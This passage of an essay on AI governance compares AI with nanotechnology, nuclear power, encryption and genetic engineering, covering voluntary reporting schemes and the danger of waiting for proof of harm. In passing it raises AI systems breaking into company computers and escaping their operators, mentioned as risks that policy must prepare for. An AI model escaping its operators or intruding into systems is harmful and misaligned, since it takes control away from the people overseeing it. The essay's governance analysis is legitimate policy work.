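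It is hard to show that nanoparticles have caused harm, even when people fall ill. In 2009 doctors in Beijing reported severe lung damage in seven women who had worked with a paste containing nanoparticles. Two of the women died. Other scientists pointed out that the workroom had almost no ventilation and that the women had also breathed chemical fumes. An AI system that breaks into a company's computers usually leaves clearer evidence, but the developer may be the only one who has it.

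### What other technologies offer

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these partly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI. He compared their security risks, their military uses, the cost of entering the field, and whether they depended on physical resources that could be controlled.

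His conclusions are conditional, which is their main strength:

- If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, something like the nuclear system might suit it.
- If the risks are small, governments could leave most decisions to technical communities, as they did with the internet.
- If AI is dangerous but cheap, public bodies and researchers would have to agree on rules together, as they did for genetic engineering.

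He uses encryption as a warning. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption for years, but determined foreign users got it anyway and American software companies lost sales. Engineers also built a weak "export-grade" option into some standards, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes linked to that practice. The restrictions failed because anyone can copy software. The lesson applies directly to AI models that people can download, less to models that stay on a company's computers, and hardly at all to AI chips.

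One difficulty with Vermeer's scheme is that a model can move from the first group to the third, because training a frontier model is very expensive but copying a finished one costs very little. A leak would move it immediately. Even without a leak, similar abilities will soon become cheap if open models keep catching up within eight months. A government that chose a nuclear-style system would therefore also need a plan for abilities that had already spread.

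The genetic engineering case also shows when a voluntary pause can work. In the 1970s biologists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and about 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions. The pause held because the field was small and its members agreed on a few technical dangers. By 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, the field was larger and the disagreements were about ethics as well as safety. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause, and Vermeer notes that even many signatories ignored it. He thinks a serious incident and a shared view of the risk might change this.

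The nuclear comparison has the largest literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it. These works describe similar stakes and military importance, but also large differences: AI is software, private companies lead its development, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz disagrees with the common criticism that the comparison is useless, arguing that much of its value doesn't depend on close similarity.

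Some researchers borrow ideas, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry over AI. Others look for past failures to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. An AI treaty that froze one country's advantage could fail for the same reason. The plan also shows that governments have seriously considered very ambitious proposals. Finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI can also be useful. Inspectors can account for uranium much more easily than for software, so several of the studies suggest monitoring chips instead.

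Hatz's defence is persuasive for ideas and warnings, but not for policies. A past failure is relevant to AI only if its cause is also present in AI, so warnings need the same check as recommendations. Another risk is comparing AI with an oversimplified past. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich objects to the common claim that nuclear technology had a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses which AI lacks. Governments negotiated that line over many years, and most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where it lay. The IAEA was founded more than a decade after the war, and President Eisenhower had proposed it partly to promote nuclear power.

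A smaller lesson comes from a Greenpeace campaigner quoted in the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017). He wished his side had worried less about nanotechnology as a whole and more about which parts of it were dangerous, and said, "We probably lost ten years because of this." The cause was a label too broad to describe any particular hazard, and "AI" is plainly too broad in the same way.

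### A lesson that transfers well: voluntary reporting

If companies can withhold safety data without consequences, many will, and those that do report will leave out much of the important data. The standard example is the American scheme for nanomaterials, which missed about 90 per cent of the materials on sale.

*Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012) gathered explanations for the low turnout, many from industry and government participants at a 2011 conference. The main one was that companies saw little benefit in joining and some danger, since a report might attract attention from regulators, campaigners or journalists. They also didn't know how the EPA would use the data. Other reasons were administrative. The EPA had no good list of companies, some firms were unsure whether their products counted, and no trade association could speak for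 such a varied industry.

The lesson applies to AI only if incentives, rather than administrative problems, were the main cause of the scheme's poor results, because officials already know who the leading AI developers are. Two facts point to incentives. First, 31 companies had joined the basic part of the scheme by the end, so the EPA knew who they were and they knew that their products counted, yet only four of the companies in the programme agreed to develop new data. Second, after the EPA began requiring a 90-day inhalation study for each new carbon nanotube product, twelve companies formed a consortium in March 2010 to deal with the agency, and by April 2011 they had proposed a shared programme of tests. They wanted to save money, and twelve nanotube makers don't represent a whole industry, but the same agency got a very different response once refusing had consequences.

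Abbott and colleagues reviewed 11 voluntary arrangements for nanotechnology, including codes of conduct and guides to safe handling, and found that none had significant monitoring or strong incentives to comply. Marchant later co-wrote *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020), which draws on voluntary measures in four fields for advice on AI.

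AI companies have some of the same reasons to hold back. A bad test result can delay a product, help a competitor or end up in a lawsuit. But they also gain more from taking part than nanomaterial makers did, so they will probably take part but share incomplete information. If, for several years, every leading developer shared its most capable models before release and reported its serious incidents without being legally required to, that would be good evidence that the lesson doesn't apply to AI.

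### A lesson that transfers poorly: waiting for proof

Officials could also take a more comfortable lesson from nanotechnology, that it is safe to ignore a feared technology until somebody proves it possible. Governments never properly investigated self-copying machines, and no harm has come of it.

Waiting was safe because such machines are either impossible or so difficult to build that people would have had plenty of warning. Somebody would first have had to demonstrate the basic reactions, then build simple tools, and then make a machine that could copy itself under laboratory conditions. Few people were trying, and each step would probably have taken years.

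Waiting for proof is reasonable only if the time between the proof and the harm is longer than the time a government needs to respond. For assemblers, proof might have come decades before harm. But governments were slow to respond even to ordinary nanomaterials, for which the main legal duties took between eight and sixteen years. Nobody knows how long before the harm proof would come for AI, and government responses are still slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026.

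Studies have the same problem. The council's report on molecular manufacturing appeared about three years after Congress asked for it, and little had changed in the laboratory by then. A three-year study of AI that began in December 2023 would be appearing now, and its designers would have planned it around GPT-4. Proof that an AI system can escape its operators might also come from an accident, since the most convincing evidence would be an actual escape.

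The philosopher Toby Ord has drawn a related warning from the atomic bomb. As Hatz summarises his argument, Soviet spies got through even the security at Los Alamos, so an AI developer should expect rivals to be close behind. It should not plan to leave its safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system, because it would have little time left.

This reasoning supports inexpensive precautions against machines that don't exist. If the precautions were expensive, sceptics could fairly object that it would justify them against any machine somebody imagines. The Foresight Institute, for example, wrote guidelines against self-copying machines that could operate on their own, and revised the guidelines six times. Abbott and colleagues credit them with helping to build an ethical consensus, and note that a 2004 design study for NASA deliberately followed them. The guidelines have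 never been tested against a working machine. Spending on precautions should rise with the evidence, and there is already much more evidence for AI than there ever was for assemblers.

### What the evidence can't settle

These lessons rest on very few cases. Hatz's 43 works all discuss the same nuclear history, so they offer many interpretations but far fewer than 43 independent tests. Nanotechnology is also one case, particularly since other governments followed the American programme. The way people choose cases could mislead them too. Muehlhauser looked for fields that resembled AI safety and had helpful sources, which leaves out fields that faded before anyone wrote about them. Vermeer ends by citing a remark from Maas, an AI governance scholar, that half the lessons from history are wrong and we don't know which half.

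Hindsight makes past decisions look better or worse than they were. Suppose that in 2003 the chance of a disaster with self-copying machines by 2026 had been one in twenty. In 19 cases out of 20, no disaster would have happened, and people would now praise the officials who had ignored the risk. The absence of a disaster is therefore only weak evidence that those officials judged the risk well.

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows what would have happened if governments had seriously funded molecular manufacturing or studied its dangers. Only fragments are available, such as NASA's small design study. Open Philanthropy (2014) also asked the scientist Adam Marblestone whether molecular manufacturing was plausible and whether people could track progress towards it, as part of an investigation of nanotechnology as a global catastrophic risk. Such work can inform a judgement,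 but it can't show what a decade of experiments would have found.

AI officials could leave better evidence than nanotechnology officials did. France's register was so informative because people could compare it with the voluntary approach the United States had tried. Britain, California and the European Union now apply different rules to many of the same AI companies. If each recorded the same few things, such as how soon it learned of a serious incident and what the company changed afterwards, they could find out within a few years which rules work.
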